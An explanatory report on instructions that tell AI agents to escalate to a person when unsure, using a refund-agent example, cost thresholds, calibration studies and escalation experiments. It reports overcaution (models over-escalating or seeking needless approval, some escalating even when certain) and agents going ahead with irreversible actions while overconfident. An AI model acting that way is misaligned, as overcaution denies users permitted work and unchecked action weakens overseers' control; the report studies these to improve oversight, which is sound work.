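# Instructions that tell AI systems to escalate when they are uncertain or their sources conflict

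## What is an escalation instruction and how is it meant to work?

An escalation instruction specifies when an AI system must stop and hand a decision to a person. A typical one is "If you are unsure, ask a supervisor." These instructions matter most when the system can act as well as talk, because actions such as making a payment or deleting a file are harder to undo than something it says.

These systems run on language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, an introductory guide for developers, explains that the model reads all the text so far and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After "The dog jumped over the", for instance, it might assign 0.77 to "fence", 0.12 to "ledge" and 0.03 to "blanket". Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one according to those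 probabilities, and the process repeats. An instruction is more text for the model to read, and it affects the output only by changing the probabilities. If the software picks tokens at random, two identical requests can end differently.

The developer of a product usually writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any user's message. A chatbot answers and waits for the next message, while an agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files, run commands and make changes whether or not its user is watching. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and permission settings. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format and the harness carries it out.

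Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent can look up orders, open policy documents, issue refunds and message a supervisor. Its system prompt tells it to ask the supervisor if it is unsure or if two policy documents disagree. On 4 January, a customer asks for a $180 refund on headphones bought on 25 November, 40 days earlier. The general returns page allows 30 days, but a seasonal notice allows 60 days for "holiday purchases" and doesn't say which dates count.

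### Escalation, abstention and clarifying questions

Escalation means handing a decision to a person instead of making it oneself. Here the agent would send both documents to the supervisor and leave the refund unpaid until the supervisor answered.

Abstention means declining to answer, and the agent does not have to notify anyone else. For example, it might tell the customer that it cannot say whether the headphones qualify. The programmer Simon Willison quotes another example from a system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude. If users ask about message limits or prices, Claude "should tell them it doesn't know" and point them to a support page. This is not escalation, because nobody receives the case.

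When a model asks a clarifying question, it requests missing information and then continues the task itself. OpenAI (2025) gave developers wording for ambiguous requests that has the model ask "up to 1–3 precise clarifying questions" or set out two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. The refund agent could sensibly ask the customer for a missing purchase date, but not which of the shop's policies takes precedence. In programming tools, the user and the supervisor are usually the same person, so developer guides write "ask the user" without distinguishing clarification from escalation.

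An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes instructions for a retail agent. Before cancelling or returning an order, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. It must transfer the customer to a human "if and only if" the request falls outside the scope of its actions, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to transfer. In the headphones example, an agent following these instructions would have a tool for processing returns and no grounds for involving a human.

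### Five steps from the rule to the supervisor

The headphones case reaches the supervisor only if the model detects that the documents disagree, judges the disagreement serious enough to escalate, still has the rule in its context, ranks the rule above finishing the task, and then sends the message and waits.

An agent has to read enough to notice that its sources conflict. If it opens the returns page, finds a clear 30-day limit and stops there, it will confidently refuse the refund without breaking any instruction. Other lines in the prompt affect how much it reads. One block that OpenAI offered for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, limits the search to "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls", which the agent would use up by looking up the order and opening one page. Another block in the same guide, labeled "Escalate once", tells the model to respond to conflicting signals with one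 more batch of searches, "then proceed". This kind of escalation doesn't involve a person, which is a reason to check what "escalate" means in any prompt that uses it.

Once the model has both documents in view, it has to decide whether the difference matters. Many differences don't. For most purchases, for example, it doesn't matter that one page has "30 days" and another has "one month". OpenAI advised developers to set a separate threshold for each tool. A shopping agent should check with the user before a payment if it is even slightly uncertain, but before a search only if it is very uncertain. The exact threshold depends on how much harm a wrong refund would do compared with an unnecessary question. Some developers add a reasoning guardrail, an instruction or setting that makes the model think through its uncertainty, its sources or the consequences of a mistake before it acts. A sample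 in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* opens with one: "Consider the reversibility and potential impact of your actions."

An escalation rule must also still be in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, when the model needs it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's window "fills up fast, and performance degrades as it fills". On long jobs, some harnesses replace earlier text with a summary. They normally resend the system prompt in full, but the summary may shorten or omit a rule that the supervisor typed halfway through. Models can also follow an instruction less reliably even when it remains in the window. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 sometimes drifted from formatting instructions in the system prompt over a long conversation, and that repeating them every three to five user messages kept it consistent. This is weak evidence about escalation at best, because formatting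 is a much less serious matter and GPT-5 is now an old model.

The escalation rule has to be ranked against the prompt's other instructions, most of which are about getting the job done. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 discusses a medical scheduling prompt that forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent but also tells the model to assign urgent patients a slot without contacting them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 used its reasoning to try to reconcile such lines, where other models might pick one at random. The refund agent has the same problem if its prompt also contains "resolve every request in one conversation". A developer can state the order of priority, but it takes care to get right. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a line that gives the user's instructions precedence over those in a skill, a file of reusable guidance that the agent loads. That suits a programmer working alone,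 but if a shop kept its escalation rule in a skill file, a customer's request for a refund would take precedence over the rule.

The last step needs a working channel to a person, and Anthropic describes how a prompt can inadvertently block it. If the agent's only payment tool already waits for a person's approval, that person sees a request only when the model calls the tool. A prompt that forbids the model to start payments therefore also stops the request from arriving. Anthropic's remedy is a separate tool that queues a payment for someone to release. The agent can keep working while it waits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The refund agent, for example, could draft both possible replies to the customer. If it paid first and mentioned its doubt afterwards, it would be reporting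 rather than escalating, because the supervisor would have nothing left to decide.

Since each step presupposes the ones before it, the chance that a case which ought to reach a person does so is a product:

$$P(\text{escalation}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

where each $p$ is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. With an invented figure of 0.95 for every step the product is about 0.77, so a model that is quite good at everything would still let nearly one case in four through. A test that counts only the final handovers cannot show which step failed.

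### Explicit triggers and triggers that need judgement

"Send refunds above $500 to a supervisor" has an explicit trigger. The model compares two numbers, and anyone can check the logs later to see whether it complied. "If unsure" is much harder to follow because the model has to estimate its own chance of being right. "If two policy documents disagree" requires some interpretation, because the returns page and the seasonal notice conflict only if the notice covers a purchase made on 25 November.

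Published instructions tend to mix broad conditions with specific ones. Anthropic's sample names broad categories, such as actions that are hard to reverse or that affect shared systems, and then lists particular cases: deleting files, dropping database tables, pushing code. A short policy that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.6 requires confirmation for "external writes, destructive actions, purchases, or a material expansion of scope". A purchase is easy to recognise, but the model has to work out whether an expansion of scope is "material".

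Explicit triggers spare the model most of the judging, but they miss some cases that should be escalated and flag others that shouldn't. The $180 headphones fall under a $500 limit, so they don't set off the trigger however badly the policies conflict. A $510 refund for a plainly broken television goes to the supervisor even though the agent would have handled it correctly, which is over-escalation.

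### Wording that tells models to ask, and wording that tells them to carry on

The same companies publish both kinds of wording, sometimes on the same page. In its guide as of November 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6 might delete files or post to outside services unless told otherwise, and offers sample text that tells it to "ask the user before proceeding" with anything destructive or hard to undo. A stricter sample for agents that handle money forbids Claude to send any payment itself, "even when a person says they have checked and approved it". For developers who want more initiative, the guide has another sample that tells Claude to "infer the most useful likely action and proceed" when the user's intent is unclear.

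OpenAI's wording for GPT-5 was blunter: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* explains that GPT-5 could be "overly deferential" and that developers often wanted an agent that would keep working. The instruction explicitly assumes that the model "can always adjust later". That is mostly true for edits to a draft program, but once the shop has paid the customer, adjusting is impossible or at least expensive. A developer who copied the block into the refund agent's prompt would cancel the escalation rule a few lines away.

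Later guides restore exceptions while still discouraging needless questions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that repeating phrases like "ask first" makes the model seek approval for safe, expected actions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and OpenAI supplied prompts to curb this. One has the model finish all the preparatory work first so that the person approves something concrete. As of December 2026, the guide's wording for GPT-6.2 tells the model to "only stop to clarify" when the task's scope changes significantly, when it is concretely blocked, when the user needs to resolve a decision, or before irreversible or destructive actions. The same guide also tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and keep going. The headphones case could fall under either instruction, depending on whether the model treats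 a refund as reversible.

This report relies partly on third-party sources for Google's wording. Agentpedia's *Strong Reasoner & Planner Agent (Official Google Template)*, a third-party copy of a system prompt from Google's documentation, begins "You are a very strong reasoner and planner" and requires planning before any action. Google's researchers evaluated the prompt on tasks where an agent must follow a complicated rulebook while dealing with a user. These tasks are close to the refund agent's situation. According to a paraphrase by Tabbit, another third party, Google advises that agents ask for clarification when an ambiguity changes the action or its risk, and request permission for high-risk changes.

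Much of this wording corrects the habits of a particular model. A line that makes one model less overcautious may make its successor not cautious enough, and vice versa, so an escalation instruction carried over from an old prompt needs testing again. Anthropic gives the same advice about its own model-specific techniques.

### Instructions, enforced approval and official guidance

Anthropic writes that its payments block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and therefore recommends that a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. This is enforced approval, a software rule that blocks an action until a person approves it, whatever the model decides. In the shop, the harness would hold every refund request until the supervisor approved it, even if the model had detected no conflict and had not applied the escalation instruction. Enforced approval covers only actions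 taken through the tool. If the agent reads the 30-day page and wrongly turns the customer away, there is no payment to block, and the shop must rely on the escalation instruction.

Singapore's official guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents recommends bringing in a person at set points. One of its four parts, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises "defining significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples. The guidance supports escalation as a practice, but it is not evidence that an instruction in the system prompt would work on its own, since an organisation could implement a checkpoint with such an instruction,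 a software block or both.

The framework also covers the people who review the agent's escalations. Computer Weekly quotes its developer, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, on automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system "that has performed reliably in the past". For example, a supervisor who has approved two hundred of the agent's refunds without finding a fault may well approve the headphones refund without reading it. The remedies include regular audits of the human oversight, as Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* also reports.

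## How unsure should a model be before it escalates, and can it tell?

An instruction such as "if unsure, ask a supervisor" doesn't say how unsure the model has to be. The sensible level depends on what it costs to have a person review a decision, $c_\ell$, and what it costs to act on a wrong one, $c_w$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's decision is right, and assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Escalating costs $c_\ell$ every time. Acting costs nothing if the model is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, which averages out at $(1-p)c_w$. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

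$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

The quantity on the far right is the escalation threshold, the probability of being right below which a model should escalate.

Suppose a review takes up $5 worth of the shop supervisor's time and a wrong refund decision costs the shop $50 on average. The model should then escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 5/50, or 90%. At 90%, deciding alone costs the same as a review, because one $50 error in every ten cases averages $5 a case. This threshold doesn't depend on how good the model is; a better model escalates less often only because more of its decisions meet the threshold. If an error cost $5,000, the threshold would be 99.9%, and the model would have to distinguish a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99% one. For actions like that, it makes more sense to require a person's approval every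 time than to tell the model to escalate if unsure.

Chow published an earlier version of this rule in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In the form given by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the classifier receives a penalty of 1 for an error and a penalty of λ, which is less than one half, for declining to answer. Its best policy is to decline whenever the most probable category has a probability below 1 − λ. If λ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, this is the threshold above. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, applied the rule to language models that hand decisions to a person, and proved that no other threshold does as well if the model's confidence is accurate. They then measured the thresholds that eight models used in practice.

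The model has to decide using its own estimate of the probability that it is right, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose it is right 82% of the time on some type of refund but estimates 92%. It acts, at an expected cost of 0.18 × $50 = $9, when escalating would have cost $5. A model that adds ten points to every estimate behaves as if the threshold were 80% instead of 90%, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. An underconfident model that is right 95% of the time but estimates 85% escalates, at a cost of $5, when acting would have had an expected cost of $2.50.

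All of the loss comes from cases near the threshold. If the model is right 60% of the time and estimates 70%, both figures are below the threshold and it escalates anyway, so the bias does no harm. A developer who knew that a model was always ten points too confident could cancel the bias by moving the threshold, but the size of the bias varies a lot between tasks, as the measurements below show.

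### When the reviewer can be wrong too

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model the reviewer is right by definition, because the correct decision is whatever the human prefers. A shop supervisor can misread a policy. If she is wrong in 4% of the cases she reviews, escalating costs $5 for her time plus 0.04 × $50 for her mistakes, or $7. Acting costs $7 when the model is right 86% of the time, so the threshold falls from 90% to 86%. A model that is right 88% of the time should now act, at an expected cost of $6. In general, with a reviewer error rate of $e$, the threshold becomes

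$$1-e-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

Automation bias can push the supervisor's error rate much higher. At worst, the supervisor approves everything the agent proposes, including all its mistakes. With the model that is right 82% of the time, escalation would then cost $14 ($5 for the review and $9 for the uncaught errors), so the shop would do better to skip the review.

A fixed error rate is also a simplification, since reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer is the general form of the rule, and Lin and colleagues credit it to Madras and colleagues (2018). It compares the model with the person on each case separately:

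$$\text{defer on case } x \text{ if}\quad L_{\text{model}}(x) > L_{\text{person}}(x) + c_{\text{ask}}$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss from letting that party decide, and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the penalty for asking. In the original method, a program learns from past examples both how to answer and when to pass the case on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that common training methods based on confidence can miss the best combination of answering and deferring, even with unlimited data. They developed a method that avoids this problem by treating "defer" as an extra category.

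Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right about each of two refunds, a wrong decision costs $50, and asking a supervisor costs $5. Acting alone then costs an average of $15 per refund. The first refund, for headphones, depends on which dates a seasonal notice was supposed to cover. The supervisor knows the dates and is right 98% of the time, so escalating costs an average of $6. The second depends on whether the customer dropped a television, and the only evidence is a blurry photo. The supervisor has the same photo and is right 72% of the time, so escalating costs an average of $19. "If unsure, ask" treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the model's uncertainty. An instruction could add that the agent should ask when the supervisor is likely to know something the agent doesn't.

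In recent work on language models, the "expert" is often a larger model. In both *ReDAct* (2026) and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model passes difficult steps to a stronger one. The arithmetic is the same, but no person makes the decision.

### Stating the stakes as a score

A prompt can give the model a threshold in the form of a scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed one for the tests that developers use to compare models. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

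$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and at 90% it costs 9.

The refund example leads to the same number. Compared with escalating, a correct decision saves the shop the $5 review, while a wrong one costs an extra $45, nine times as much. A developer could therefore tell the refund agent that a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and escalating scores 0.

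Other scoring rules imply a threshold without stating it, so someone who picks reasonable-looking scores might be surprised by the threshold they set. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being correct is worth 2*p* − 1 points on average, which beats 0.4 only if *p* is above 70%.

A scoring rule sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it, but the model still has to estimate that likelihood in each case. Under the 9-point penalty, the model that is right 82% of the time but estimates 92% would answer and lose an average of 0.8 points per question.

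Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that tuning models to do well on ordinary tests tends to teach them to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model failed to follow a plain instruction to abstain, though one question is weak evidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presented the argument about tests in *Nature* in May 2026. The 2025 paper leaves open whether existing models would adjust their answers correctly as the stated confidence threshold changes.

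### Where a confidence estimate comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one, either as a percentage or as a choice from a list of phrases. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a ten-point range. Asking works with any model and takes little extra compute, but the model generates the estimate as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not reflect how the model arrived at that answer.

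Software can also read confidence from the token probabilities. If the refund agent has to answer "yes" or "no" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, that number is a measure of its confidence. Longer answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways, which splits the probability between them. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris". Some companies also don't show developers their models' token probabilities.

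The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the agent approves the headphones refund in seven runs out of ten, its confidence is roughly 70%. Ten runs take ten times as much compute, and agreement doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, such as always stopping at the returns page. Lin and colleagues also point out that if an agent sends a message or deletes a file during one run, the next run starts from a different state.

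An escalation instruction in a system prompt normally relies on the first method or something vaguer, because the model decides whether it is "unsure" without writing down a number. Token probabilities and repeated runs are mainly useful to software outside the model that applies its own threshold.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

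To escalate the right cases, a model has to be calibrated and also give its correct decisions higher confidence than its wrong ones. Suppose the refund agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every refund. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90% it would send the supervisor every case. The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

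Early results were fairly encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models of the time were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. According to Lin and colleagues, the paper also found that further training on human preferences could make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that confidence stated in words was better calibrated than token probabilities in some settings. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) compared ways of asking and found models overconfident. The models in all three studies are long out of date.

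Recent studies still find that models are overconfident. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found overconfidence in every model it tested and notes that this matches Xiong and colleagues' result. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that stated confidence rises with accuracy but changes too little with task difficulty. Models tended to be overconfident on logic problems and on spotting false statements. This is a problem for escalation, which is meant for hard cases.

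The same paper found that models tend to round. Among ordinary chat models, 91.4% of the stated figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% among reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. If a model only ever says 85% or 90%, a threshold of 86% has the same effect as one of 89%.

Developers often add a reasoning guardrail, hoping that reasoning first will help a model detect its own uncertainty. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the stated confidence of reasoning models tracked their accuracy more closely than that of chat models. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which models became more overconfident when given a larger reasoning budget. These results can both be true, because the first compares different kinds of model, while the second gives the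 same model more time to reason, which is closer to what a guardrail does.

*Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) measured the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved each problem. Working through the problem often improved the estimate. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. An error of 0.472 means that stated confidence and accuracy were on average 47 points apart, while the $9 refund example needed a gap of only ten. GPT-5.4 was no better on logic, with an error of 0.483 before it started. Both models did better on trivia questions, which test recall.

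The effect of reasoning also depends on how one measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, including Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3-9B. Reasoning usually made token probabilities a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all sixteen comparisons. A likely explanation is that once the model has written out an argument for an answer, that answer is almost certain to follow, however bad the argument. Running the model again may produce a different argument.

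*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether it can solve this kind of problem, from its confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. An escalation instruction could use either. The refund agent could use the first to escalate a type of case it handles badly before working on it, and the second to catch a bad decision just before acting on it.

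*CALIBER* trains models to give both estimates and reports better calibration with little loss of accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that such training is limited by the narrow range of confidence levels that reasoning models state at the start. They rarely produce other levels, so the training has few chances to reward them. Teaching the model to use a wider range first, with targets based on how often its own attempts succeed, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. These experiments used open-weight models and standard tests, which are quite different from an agent's work handling refunds.

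### Agents are overconfident about whole tasks

An agent has to judge whether a long series of actions will succeed. In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks that mostly required changes to several files. For each task, a second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. It gave one estimate before the work began, more during it, and another after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change).

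| Model | Mean predicted success, finished patch | Actual success | AUROC before starting | AUROC, finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro rated most of its patches as close to 100% likely to work, but only about a fifth of those did. If it had been told to escalate whenever its estimate was below 90%, it would have escalated few of its failures.

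All three models separated good patches from bad ones slightly better before starting than after seeing the finished patch. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, that a tidy-looking patch is reassuring. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, which in fact failed, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82%.

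Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but more than doubled the cost per task. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so the prompt lowered its confidence without helping it tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell twice as much on bad patches as on good ones, although this difference too could be due to chance.

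A statistical correction fitted to past results reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01. But the correction doesn't change how the model ranks patches, and that ranking is poor, with an AUROC of 0.58. The corrected model would presumably give most patches a confidence near 35% and escalate nearly all of them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, but concluded that the scores were useful for ranking cases. How much a correction can achieve therefore depends on the agent and the task.

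An agent that checks its confidence one step at a time can miss a high risk of failing the whole task. If it has a 98% chance of getting each step right given that the earlier ones went well, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task only 36% of the time. A rule to escalate when confidence in a step falls below 90% would never be triggered. Software can't simply multiply the agent's confidence in each step to get the overall chance of success, because mistakes are often related. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true figure is 50% if both depend on the same result of one coin toss, and zero if they depend on opposite results.

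In August 2026, Lin and colleagues asked agents to estimate at every step the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two agents answered HotpotQA questions, which require looking things up in several articles, and two did simulated household chores in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives average stated confidence minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
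|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four models were badly overconfident towards the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro's late figure comes from only 13 estimates, and the other three models are small or old, so the direction of the error matters more than its exact size. The overconfidence arises partly because successful runs tend to finish early. An agent still looking for the right cupboard at step 45 will probably fail, but it doesn't lower its estimate accordingly.

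In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than any estimate the agent gave of its chances. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence scored 0.293, so it was usually *more* confident in the runs that failed. An explicit trigger such as "ask for help after 30 steps" would probably have worked better there than "ask if you are unsure". On question answering, however, Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were too short for the step count to predict failure, and its stated confidence was the better guide.

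### Why the warning has to come before the irreversible step

Even an accurate warning is useless if it comes too late. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. The risk of failure might be the same in both cases, but a person can do far more about the first. They therefore argue that the decision to intervene should depend on how much the intervention would improve the outcome:

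$$A = E[\,U \mid \text{escalate now}\,] - E[\,U \mid \text{continue}\,]$$

$U$ is the value of the final result and $E$ is its expected value. If $U$ already includes the cost of the review, the agent should escalate when $A$ is positive. The simple threshold is the special case in which the person can always correct the result at the same cost.

In the shop, suppose again that the agent has an 82% chance of being right and the supervisor makes no mistakes. A $5 review before the payment prevents an expected loss of $9, so escalating gains the shop $4. After the payment, the agent is just as unsure, but the shop might get its money back from only one wrong refund in four. The same review then prevents $2.25 of expected loss and leaves the shop $2.75 worse off.

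Waiting can also help, because the agent may learn something that settles the matter. If the refund agent escalates as soon as it sees the 30-day limit, it never opens the seasonal notice that might have answered the question. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the model decides at each step whether to hand over or gather one more piece of evidence. Reading another policy document takes little time and commits the agent to nothing, so it can keep reading until just before it issues the refund.

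Escalating when confidence drops only works if it drops more in the runs that are going to fail. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each programming task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed, so a supervisor who stepped in whenever it fell would have been about as likely to interrupt a successful run as a failing one.

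Lin and colleagues could find the exact step at which an agent first went wrong in ALFWorld, because the simulation includes a planner that calculates how far the agent is from its goal. The first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, their average confidence in what they were doing was 86% and 84%, respectively. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than one in ten of them went on to complete the task, because the agent had used too many of its 50 steps undoing the mistake.

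A developer can't rely on a model to become unsure at the right moment, but can at least specify in the instruction when it should check for reasons to doubt. The refund agent, for example, should compare the policy documents immediately before it calls the payment tool, even if nothing seems wrong.

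## Does telling a model to escalate when unsure change its decisions?

To measure what an escalation instruction changes, researchers need to know what a model does without one. In 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this for eight models by having them predict decisions that people had made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

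Each test took two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a statistic about similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, the model was shown its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The statistic roughly indicated how reliable the prediction would be, so the researchers could study the decision to escalate separately from the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

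All eight models tended to escalate less as accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how much they escalated overall. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
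| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The refund agent in the last section needed a threshold of 90%. GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick are close to that, while GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead with a refund decision that had a 60% chance of being right. Neither the maker nor the size of a model predicts its threshold, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are 38 points apart. A shop that switched from one to the other to save money could change how often its agent escalates without changing the prompt.

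### How confident the models acted

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the statistic, so that each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate from the model's behaviour rather than asking for a confidence figure. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan cases both without a statistic and with one giving 85% accuracy, they would conclude that its own estimate was about 85%.

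By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, or 66%. A developer who checked only GPT-5-mini's average calibration would have missed large errors on some types of case. Its inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its confidence was 38 points too low for some types of loan application and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments.

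The method assumes that a model escalates because it doubts its answer, which isn't always true. In a fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the accuracy statistic made little difference. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which usually preferred to act, escalated about two-thirds of these cases. The models apparently escalated because of the subject alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left these dilemmas out of their main results.

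### Telling the model what a mistake costs

The next experiment added one sentence to the second turn: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." At that ratio, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers counted how often Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini made the right choice by this standard, with and without extra reasoning. Extra reasoning meant turning on thinking mode for Qwen3.5-9B and raising the reasoning setting from "minimal" to "medium" for GPT-5-mini.

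| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost improved GPT-5-mini's choices by 11 points and hardly affected Qwen3.5-9B's. The claim in the paper's introduction that stating the cost alone "has no effect" is roughly true only of Qwen. Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen either. It made the model's predictions more accurate, but the model escalated less and so acted in too many cases that it should have escalated.

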